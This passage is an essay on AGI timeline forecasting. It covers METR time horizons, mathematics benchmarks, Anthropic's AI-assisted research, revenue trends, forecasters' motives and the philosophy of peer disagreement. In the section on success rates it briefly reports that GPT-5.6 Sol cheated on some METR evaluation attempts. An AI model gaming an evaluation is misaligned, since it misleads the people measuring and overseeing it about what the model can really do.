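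Progress was also rapid in the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could finish. With the memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Sceptics have a better objection, which is that the games have fixed rules and clear goals. TNW reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra beat its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks but did worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value. A long-timeline forecaster can accept the score of 99.9% and still doubt that it is strong evidence of how well Astra would do most jobs.

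### The time horizon's trend and its success bar

METR originally estimated that the time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Todd says his forecasts from that time were often halfway between the fast and slow trends, and were too low because the fast trend continued.

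Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge the measure's flaws but call it the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

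Both the shorter doubling time and the lower threshold bring the forecast forward. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours, roughly where it stood before METR published its result for Mythos. If it doubled every 5.5 months, it would reach three working years (6,000 hours) in about 66 months. If it doubled every four months, it would reach one working year in about 42. The lower threshold accounts for six to nine months of the 24-month difference, depending on which change we make first. That threshold came from an impression of one model rather than from METR's trend. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than this calculation implies because he expects AI to speed up AI research.

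Steve Newman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's original study in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. He argues that we can learn little about AGI from the study, except that it is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend at the time supported him. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in the spring of 2025, and at seven months per doubling they would not have reached 2,000 hours until 2031. At the faster rate of four months per doubling, they would reach it in late 2028, which weakens his argument against the aggressive forecasts.

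Newman's other point has held up better. He notes that language models beat people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Performance on one benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

The choice of success rate also changes the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The two figures differ by 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the recent rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's 50% estimate was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how evaluators counted the attempts in which it cheated. Those estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, so two people who agreed about everything the model did could still place it a year and a half apart on the same trend line.

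The two sides also disagree about whether a job is mostly a series of tasks like METR's. Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, says that many AI researchers' tasks amount to work that takes a person a few hours. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, wrote this when the longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours. If he is right, AI can already attempt much of a researcher's work. A long-timeline forecaster can agree about the individual tasks but think the hard part of the job is choosing them, combining them and noticing when one has gone wrong.

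### Mathematics and the value of a checkable answer

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In forecasts he began making in August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The best model solves nearly all the problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, so Epoch AI now considers even that tier saturated.

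Todd thinks he misjudged this partly because he treated every percentage point as an equal step. Scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

AI also began to produce new mathematics. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released manuscripts on hundreds of other open problems. Formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years. But the median researcher in a December 2024 survey hadn't expected AI to solve a problem of that kind until about 2054, and Todd had given it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November Alpöge and Claude claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unverified according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

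Patel thinks AI research will follow mathematics. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he writes that AI research is "surprisingly similar" to the mathematics that AI does best, because in both fields a very persistent system can find many results that nobody has had time to look for. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI is becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics, but says this doesn't automatically give it superhuman judgment elsewhere. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof almost perfectly, which gives the AI unlimited practice.

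Checking helps because it lets a system fail often and still succeed. If an AI gets each part of a ten-part project right 80% of the time, and nobody can spot the mistakes, the whole project comes out right only 11% of the time. If a computer can recognize a correct answer and the AI can try each part up to three times, the chance of success rises to 92%, provided that one failed attempt doesn't make the next more likely to fail.

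Redwood Research has found that this advantage is larger than it expected. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI's 50% time horizon seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the four times Redwood had expected. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. These figures led Redwood to expect faster progress, but they also support the sceptics' claim that results on checkable work exaggerate what AI can do on other work.

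The new proofs showed that the gap between answering hard questions that already have answers and having new insights is small, at least in mathematics. Todd had thought this gap might be large. That possibility was a common reason for long timelines, and anyone who relied on it should now expect AGI sooner. The proofs are much weaker evidence about work that a computer can't check, because a new proof is as easy to check as an old one.

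AI research falls between the two. A computer can measure whether a new training method makes a small model more accurate, and Patel's comparison seems fair for such experiments. Testing whether the method still helps in the largest models can take weeks and a lot of computing power, so an AI can't simply try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work.

### One graph of Claude's research, two conclusions

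In September 2026 Anthropic published a graph showing how much of its research and development Claude did, and how independently. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, though Anthropic said it hadn't seen a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Lifland and colleagues extended the graph's trends and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Naam noticed that in the same graph Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation assumes that full autonomy is further along the same curve, while Naam treats it as a separate achievement that nobody has yet seen.

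A rule of thumb from Epoch AI implies an 80% time horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Naam gets about 15 minutes from OpenAI's real research tasks. That 16-fold gap is hard to reconcile with Redwood's factor of two or three. But Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't directly comparable, and his figure counts only tasks that the AI completed without human intervention. People may have intervened in some of the others to save time, not because the AI was failing.

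His main argument is about feedback. Naam estimates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified version shows why that matters. Suppose each improvement leads to a further one that is a fraction *r* as large, which leads to another, and so on:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1

If *r* is 0.2, the feedback increases the total progress from each improvement to 1.25 times the original amount, then dies out. If *r* is 1 or more, the loop sustains itself and total progress has no limit.

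METR's report on Anthropic came out two months later and weakened one of Naam's arguments, which Noahpinion had summarized as the claim that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives roughly the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

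In the simple formula above, a factor of 1.7 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.4. That is at least twice what Naam's estimate implies, but less than half of what is required for a runaway loop. The formula is too crude to settle the matter, but it does separate the question of whether AI is speeding up research now from the question of whether the loop is getting stronger as AI improves. People often confuse the two. Lifland and colleagues expect the loop to get stronger quickly. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also summarizes, think new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would weaken the loop.

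Sceptics can point to several weaknesses in METR's estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also relays METR's warning that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. The acceleration also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

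METR also listed reasons for error in the other direction. If AI takes over more research tasks, progress could speed up further, and METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, since its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

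Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with much of the report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly because the missing details could help other companies go faster.

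Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and its own trial had already found that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. The amount of code is a more objective measure but needs just as much interpretation. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

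### Record sales in a normal economy

Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there haven't been any.

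Someone with short timelines can say that customers are paying for real work and the wider effects will follow. Someone with long timelines can reply, as Narayanan does, that organizations change slowly and selling a tool is much easier than rebuilding a business around it. A bank's spending on Claude counts as revenue for Anthropic whether or not it raises the bank's profits, so sales can grow fast even if customers' gains are modest. But if those gains never grow, customers should eventually stop paying.

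In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found this division within its panel, even among people whose numerical forecasts were similar. Some panelists thought a bubble explained the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centers. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

The panel also disagreed about why beginners' share of technology hiring had fallen. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but about 7% by late 2025. Some forecasters blamed AI, which can do some of the work companies once gave to beginners, and others pointed to the wider economy. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040, which fits either explanation.

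The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. AI revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of that, too little to expect to see in growth figures yet. If it tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years, and the effect would be obvious. The absence of large economic effects so far is therefore weak evidence about whether revenue will keep growing that fast. That depends mostly on whether businesses will let AI take over whole jobs once they run out of easy uses for it.

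### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

In 2025, many short-timeline forecasters moved their dates later, which suggests that not everyone reads new results to suit their existing view. That December, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with central dates about four years later than its old ones. The Japanese editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the change to physical limits that the new model included, such as shortages of electricity and chips. The group's members then moved their forecasts earlier again as the results of 2026 came in.

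| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI Futures model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

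The milestone changes from automating coding in April to automating research in August. Research is harder to automate, so the later date in August doesn't mean Kokotajlo had come to expect slower progress. The rows also mix a model's output with personal forecasts, which take account of things the model leaves out.

Metaculus forecasts followed the same path in 2025 but hardly moved in the first half of 2026. In February, according to 80,000 Hours, its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both two years later than a year before. By late July the median was October 2032. The two groups were forecasting different milestones, and the Metaculus question includes robotic abilities, which that spring's coding results hardly involved. The July figure also predates METR's report on Anthropic.

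Opinion changed quickly. Wiblin recorded a video about why so many AI experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but opinion had begun to shift again before he published it.

### Disagreements within each camp

People who worry about powerful AI arriving soon often reject one another's readings of the evidence. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. Todd wrote that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

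The same people disagreed again over METR's November report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz said Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But in his review of the new forecasts, Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

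Sceptics don't all give the same answers either. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra AGI but described it as a "step-function change" in what the best models can do.

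## Community, incentives and motivated reasoning

Forecasters with short and long timelines often attribute each other's forecasts to friends, employers and reputations. Sceptics say that people who expect AGI soon mostly talk to one another and often earn their living from AI. People with short timelines reply that many professors and superforecasters would be embarrassed if AGI came soon. These accusations tend to conflate five mechanisms, each of which should produce different evidence.

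| Mechanism | What we should see | Among people with short timelines | Among people with long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People held the view before they joined the group | Someone who expects AGI soon takes a job in AI safety | Someone who doesn't goes into another field |
| Deference | Forecasts cluster around those of a few well-known people | Readers adopt Kokotajlo's dates | Readers adopt LeCun's doubts |
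| Identity-protective reasoning | People judge evidence differently when their group has a stake in it | A safety researcher excuses a missed date | A known critic of AI hype excuses a passed test |
| Money and career | Views follow the employer, and people say one thing in public and another in private | An executive is raising money | An academic needs funding for a rival method |
| The wish for one's work to matter | People prefer dates that make their own work important | A researcher hopes to be present at the decisive moment | A scientist hopes machines won't make her skills worthless |

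Selection can make a group unrepresentative even if every member reasons well. Identity-protective reasoning is more damaging, because it affects how people weigh the evidence.

### Who goes into AI research

People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make it their career, so AI researchers may have expected fast progress before they knew much about the subject. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this applies even more to AGI researchers. In predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The samples were tiny, with six predictions in each of the last two groups.

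Selection would produce this pattern, but so would expertise, if AGI researchers know something that others don't. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, would produce it too. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares the patterns these explanations predict and concludes that they are too similar to tell apart. Asking students when they expect AGI before they choose a field, and again five years later, would be more informative. If selection explains the gap, students who later become AGI researchers should already give earlier dates than other students in the first survey.

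Selection also affects who answers surveys about AI. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to run an AI safety organization, so a survey of AI safety leaders will mostly miss that view. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This reduces concern about bias in who replied, but it doesn't correct for who became an AI researcher.

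Temperament may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in its 2023 collaboration spent longer on each question and met more deadlines than the concerned participants. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who had already proved themselves in long tournaments, so their diligence may have little to do with their views on AI.

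### Counting independent opinions

Nobody can check every argument about AI, so it is often sensible to defer to someone who knows more. But this can go wrong when that person is also deferring. Suppose several forecasters each start out thinking AGI is as likely to be near as far, and each gets a private hint that is right two thirds of the time. They take turns saying "near" or "far", and go with their own hint if the evidence is tied. If the first two say "near", a third whose hint is "far" is outnumbered, so she should say "near" too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their answers no longer reveal their hints. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred people can agree because of two hints, and when two hints match, there is a one in five chance that both are wrong.

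AGI forecasters publish probabilities and arguments, which makes a pure cascade less likely. But people can still defer to whoever makes an argument. One reader of a 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, warned in the discussion that people who hear an expert's technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them when they are mostly trusting the expert. Another participant, Sam Clarke, admitted he had often done this. When an informal online survey asked people who they deferred to, the most common answers were their own impressions and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as anyone else. One reader of the results suspected that even their "own" view was heavily influenced by having heard Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

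Sceptics also feel pressure to conform. One who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1% wrote that his best guess might be below 0.01%, and that he wanted to give a higher figure only to stay closer to other people's forecasts. He considered this a bad practice.

We can estimate how much shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* people are equally reliable, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging their forecasts is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

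*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, 100 people are worth 100/50.5, or about two, independent opinions. Adding another 900 people would barely help, because the number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is two. Ten people with *r* = 0.1 are worth about five independent opinions, so they should count for more than the hundred.

The formula concerns errors, so agreement alone doesn't make *r* high. A hundred people may agree because they all read good evidence correctly. Nobody can measure *r* for AGI dates until AGI arrives, but results on other questions suggest it isn't low among sceptics either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results that later surprised people.

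Anonymity can reduce deference to famous experts. In the Delphi method, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experts forecast anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds of group feedback. A 2025 review covered 13 such studies of AI's future. The feedback can still make everyone's errors more alike, so the forecasts made before it are worth keeping.

### Forecasts that nobody can check soon

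The legal scholar Dan Kahan studies what he calls identity-protective cognition, the tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep us in good standing with our group. In his best-known experiment, people read a table of invented results. When the results were about a skin cream, people with good numerical skills usually interpreted them correctly. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, those people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. The experiment found that numerical skill made this bias worse, but not all later replications have. Kahan argues that the bias arises because a mistaken opinion about gun laws does one person almost no harm, while disagreeing with friends can do a lot.

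Forecasts about the distant future give people a similar incentive. Before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock identified slow feedback on accuracy as an obstacle to forecasting existential risks (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022). Karger and colleagues later used slow feedback to explain why four months of discussion had changed so little. They consider the result puzzling if the participants were Bayesians who weighed evidence carefully, but less puzzling if they were people of limited rationality who looked for confirming evidence, and did so more freely when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them.

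Two findings about the strongest proponents of AI risk fit this explanation. Their long-run forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-run forecasts, which could soon be checked against results, were not. They also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other people would forecast.

Neither finding is decisive. Even an unbiased person who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain without bias, because the tournament paid people to predict one another's long-run forecasts. But someone who finds an argument overwhelming has some reason to expect it to persuade others, and may have misjudged how much. A sceptic who gives a 0.1% chance of disaster by 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment, so the confirmation-seeking explanation should apply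 to sceptics too.

In the 2023 collaboration, both groups said they would learn a lot about AI risk from whether their peers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as a sign of how strongly social groups predict beliefs, and mentions motivated reasoning as one possible reason the two sides barely converged. But learning from peers can also be reasonable, because if several well-informed colleagues become worried, they have probably seen something worrying.

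Researchers could separate the two interpretations by asking participants how they would respond if an equally well-informed member of the other group changed their mind. Someone who only wants information should give this at least as much weight as a friend's change of mind. But even when people look to their colleagues only for information, they may all wait for each other to change their minds, and evidence that would have persuaded each of them separately may then persuade nobody.

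### Laboratory staff and investors

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon benefits AI companies commercially, because their leaders' predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy (Fortune, 2025). The same article quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that larger language models alone would not reach human-level AI. Over three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took a similar view.

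Money doesn't explain LeCun's position very well, since his employer was building large language models. Reputation might, because he had spent years developing a different approach. Many academics have a similar incentive, since they can't afford to train the largest models and their own methods will look more valuable if those models stall.

If money strongly affected forecasts, laboratory staff should expect much faster progress than outsiders. The evidence that they do is weaker than the executives' statements suggest. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, only 32 of 408 comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about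 the people with the most to gain.

Karger and colleagues asked similar groups about AI's economic effects between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, academic economists and the general public, expected substantial advances by 2030. Economists gain little if AI succeeds, so their agreement is hard to attribute to money. However, "substantial advances" is a much lower bar than AGI.

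Investors and founders do give early dates. *Cerebral Valley conference AI anonymous survey* reports a poll of more than 300 people, mostly founders of AI companies. When asked when an expert committee would declare that AGI existed under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, they most often answered 2030. Because the poll was anonymous, they weren't trying to impress customers, though they may have persuaded themselves that AGI was near. But wishful thinking about money should have made their revenue forecasts too high, and their median forecast for OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was $30 billion, which the company seems to have passed by the summer.

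Many insiders have also called for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. He also signed Pacing the Frontier, a public statement by employees of AI companies. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatures by July 28, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Of these, 267 were anonymous, perhaps because some signatories feared for their careers.

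Some executives may issue warnings for profit, since warnings advertise how powerful the product is and new rules might hold back competitors. But if the profit motive would lead executives both to boast and to call for restraint, neither behavior is evidence of that motive.

### Predicting AGI within one's own lifetime

People who want their work to matter, or who hope AI will save them from death, might predict AGI just before they expect to die. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes. She had looked at people who predicted that we would one day copy our minds into computers, and each seemed to expect this at about the time they would turn 70. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept her data.

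Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 95 dated predictions made since 1950 and could estimate the predictor's expected date of death for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, put AI within five years of that date. This is not much more than chance, since about 17% would fall in that range if predictions were scattered evenly over the 60 years around each person's expected death.

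AI Impacts later found a correlation of only −0.017 between a person's age and the number of years until they expected AI. If the Maes-Garreau law held and people expected AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, someone ten years older would expect it about ten years sooner, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The law might still hold for technologies that would save lives more directly, such as copying minds.

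AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good also expect it sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey allows a crude version of this test. In it, 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for reliable eight-hour software work by AI, and the public gave the latest. This pattern is consistent with wishful thinking, but the three groups differ in many other ways. Wishful thinking also doesn't account for people like Kokotajlo, who expect AGI soon and fear it.

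People who fear AI can also want to matter. One reader of the 2023 collaboration argued that the concerned participants, if right, would be among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their forecasts to 2 or 3%. The stakes probably are unequal, but superforecasters also have a reputation to protect. They are known for beating experts by distrusting dramatic stories, and that reputation would suffer if one came true.

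Armstrong and Sotala found evidence for the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. In their data, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. A date about 20 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but distant enough that nobody can prove it wrong for most of a career.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that they had apparently mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how people arrived at a prediction for one recording whether they were experts. Armstrong then regrouped the data by field. AGI researchers placed AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, and other AI researchers did so in 27%.

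Fear of embarrassment would explain very late forecasts even better, since a 60-year-old professor who predicts AGI in 2080 will probably not live to be proved wrong. It doesn't explain Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 well, because that forecast could embarrass him within about a year.

### "You only believe that because of your circle"

A sceptic might use this evidence to dismiss a forecaster's short timelines altogether. Set out in steps, the argument is:

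1. She expects AGI soon because of the people around her.
2. They would have led her to expect it soon whether or not it was near.
3. A person should give up a belief that has no connection with the truth.
4. So she should give up her short timelines.

A forecaster may have reached her view on timelines before joining her group, so the view may have led her to the group rather than the reverse. The database of older predictions doesn't suggest much copying either. A participant in the forum discussion *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to* had the impression that the people in the database very rarely cited one another. Today's forecasters cite one another constantly, so it is more plausible now that a group shapes its members' views.

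Even if someone's friends caused her belief about AGI timelines, that alone doesn't undermine it. Most of us believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because other people told us, and we are right to, because they would probably have told us something else if the evidence had been different. In *You Just Believe That Because…*, the philosopher Roger White asks how learning the cause of a belief could undermine it, and he is sceptical of many arguments that it does. A belief's origin counts against it if that origin has no connection with the truth, and whoever challenges the belief has to show this.

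The argument therefore depends on its second step. Suppose the forecaster gave AGI by 2035 a 20% chance before she met these people and gives it 70% now. Her odds have risen from 1:4 to 7:3, a factor of about nine. If her friends would have persuaded her just as easily in a world where AGI was far away, her change of mind is not evidence about timelines and she should return to 20%. If they would have persuaded her less easily in that world, because some of their arguments depend on real results, she should keep part of the increase. With a likelihood ratio of 3, her estimate should be 43%.

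She can also try to set aside her friends' opinions and reassess the arguments. This helps only up to a point, because her friends may have influenced which objections seem serious to her. Checking some of the arguments with capable people outside the group would be a better test.

If the argument succeeds, it returns her to her starting point but gives her no reason to adopt the sceptic's date. An economist who trained in a department where nobody took AGI seriously has to answer the same argument, and if both answer it badly, we learn only that neither opinion is worth much as evidence.

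Judging forecasters by their motives is also a poor substitute for checking their forecasts. In Epoch AI's survey, people with earlier and later AGI timelines predicted the AI results of 2025 about equally well, so neither group's motives seem to have hurt its short-term accuracy much. In Todd's comparison, company leaders had the most money at stake but still forecast more accurately than superforecasters, who had far less to gain.

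## Whether the two sides should treat each other as equals

AGI forecasters have only weak grounds for dismissing one another because of their motives or social circles. Without better grounds, a forecaster has to decide how to respond when someone just as capable reads the same evidence and chooses a different date. Philosophers have debated this problem for about two decades, mostly using much simpler examples of disagreement.

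### A disputed restaurant bill

An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you about a question and as good at judging the evidence. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) uses a more demanding test, under which you count someone as a peer if you think each of you is equally likely to be the one who is wrong when you disagree. A forecaster can consider her opponent brilliant, honest and well read and still not count him as a peer in this sense, because she expects him to be wrong whenever they disagree.

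The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks both should consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

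Suppose the second friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first friend could then more or less ignore him. According to Christensen, this is because she has compared the share with the total, a check far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has good reason to think her friend hasn't. Saying that $450 is wrong wouldn't be enough to justify ignoring him, because she could have said the same about $45.

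Elga explains it slightly differently. Before the meal, the diner would have said that if she ever found her friend's answer absurd, he would probably be wrong. Elga adds that this no longer holds if he finds her answer equally absurd and each of them has been right in half of their past arguments of this kind. AGI forecasters are often in that position. Some sceptics find 2027 absurd, some people with short timelines find 2060 absurd, and neither reaction is much evidence of who is wrong once each side knows about the other's.

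Both explanations respect what philosophers call the independence principle, under which you set aside the disputed reasoning when deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees with you. You can trust them less because they are drunk or skipped a check, but not merely because they reached a different answer.

### The case for equal weight

Elga and Christensen defend versions of the equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. In Elga's main argument, two people watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was a much better judge than the other person, without having learned any of the results.

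AGI forecasters are especially likely to mistake their own conclusions for a track record because they may wait decades to find out who was right. Someone who has spent ten years concluding that her opponents are wrong may start to feel that she has a record of being right.

Christensen uses an example of two doctors who have studied the same patient to show how disagreement affects decisions. One is 65% confident in diagnosis A and the other is 65% confident in diagnosis B. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't admit that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported as hers and then order the painful treatment anyway. If the colleague were slightly more reliable, the first doctor should lean towards B. So if they are equally reliable, she should move about halfway towards her colleague's view.

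### When one side has read the evidence better

The opposite view, steadfastness, allows people to keep their opinions when a peer disagrees. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defended a version in which whoever has judged the evidence correctly need not change their mind. Christensen replies that if a diner calculates his share of the bill as $43 while 17 expert calculators all get $45, he would be irrational to remain just as confident, even if $43 turned out to be correct.

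In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly later gave up part of his position. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof, then shows it to her colleagues, who all independently declare it unsound. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, but that the proof still gives her some reason to believe the result. On this view, which he calls the total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and how their peers judged it.

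Kelly objects that equal weight seems to discard the original evidence. Suppose one person gives a claim 80%, another gives it 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, even though only one of them made a mistake. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Under equal weight, it is reasonable for both to move to 80%. Similarly, two forecasters who misread the same METR study could apparently justify their mistake by averaging their estimates.

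The horse races don't refute Kelly's view, because he doesn't claim that people should favor themselves in every disagreement. Sometimes the evidence will show that the other person was right. He also argues that people who correctly recognize what their evidence supports are usually better justified in that judgment than people who get it wrong.

Kelly's view may be right, but it gives Kokotajlo and Erdil little practical help, because each presumably thinks he has read the evidence correctly. An onlooker could use it to say which of them should revise his view more, but only after working out what the evidence supports, which is what the two disagree about.

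In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, Lackey (2008) rejects both general rules. For her, how far a disagreement should move you depends on how confident you were justified in being beforehand, and on what you know about your own situation. The diner who hears "$450" is very strongly justified in rejecting it, because one share can't exceed the whole bill, and she may know that she is alert without being sure that her friend is. By this standard most AGI forecasters should move toward the other side's dates, since nobody's case for a date is that secure.

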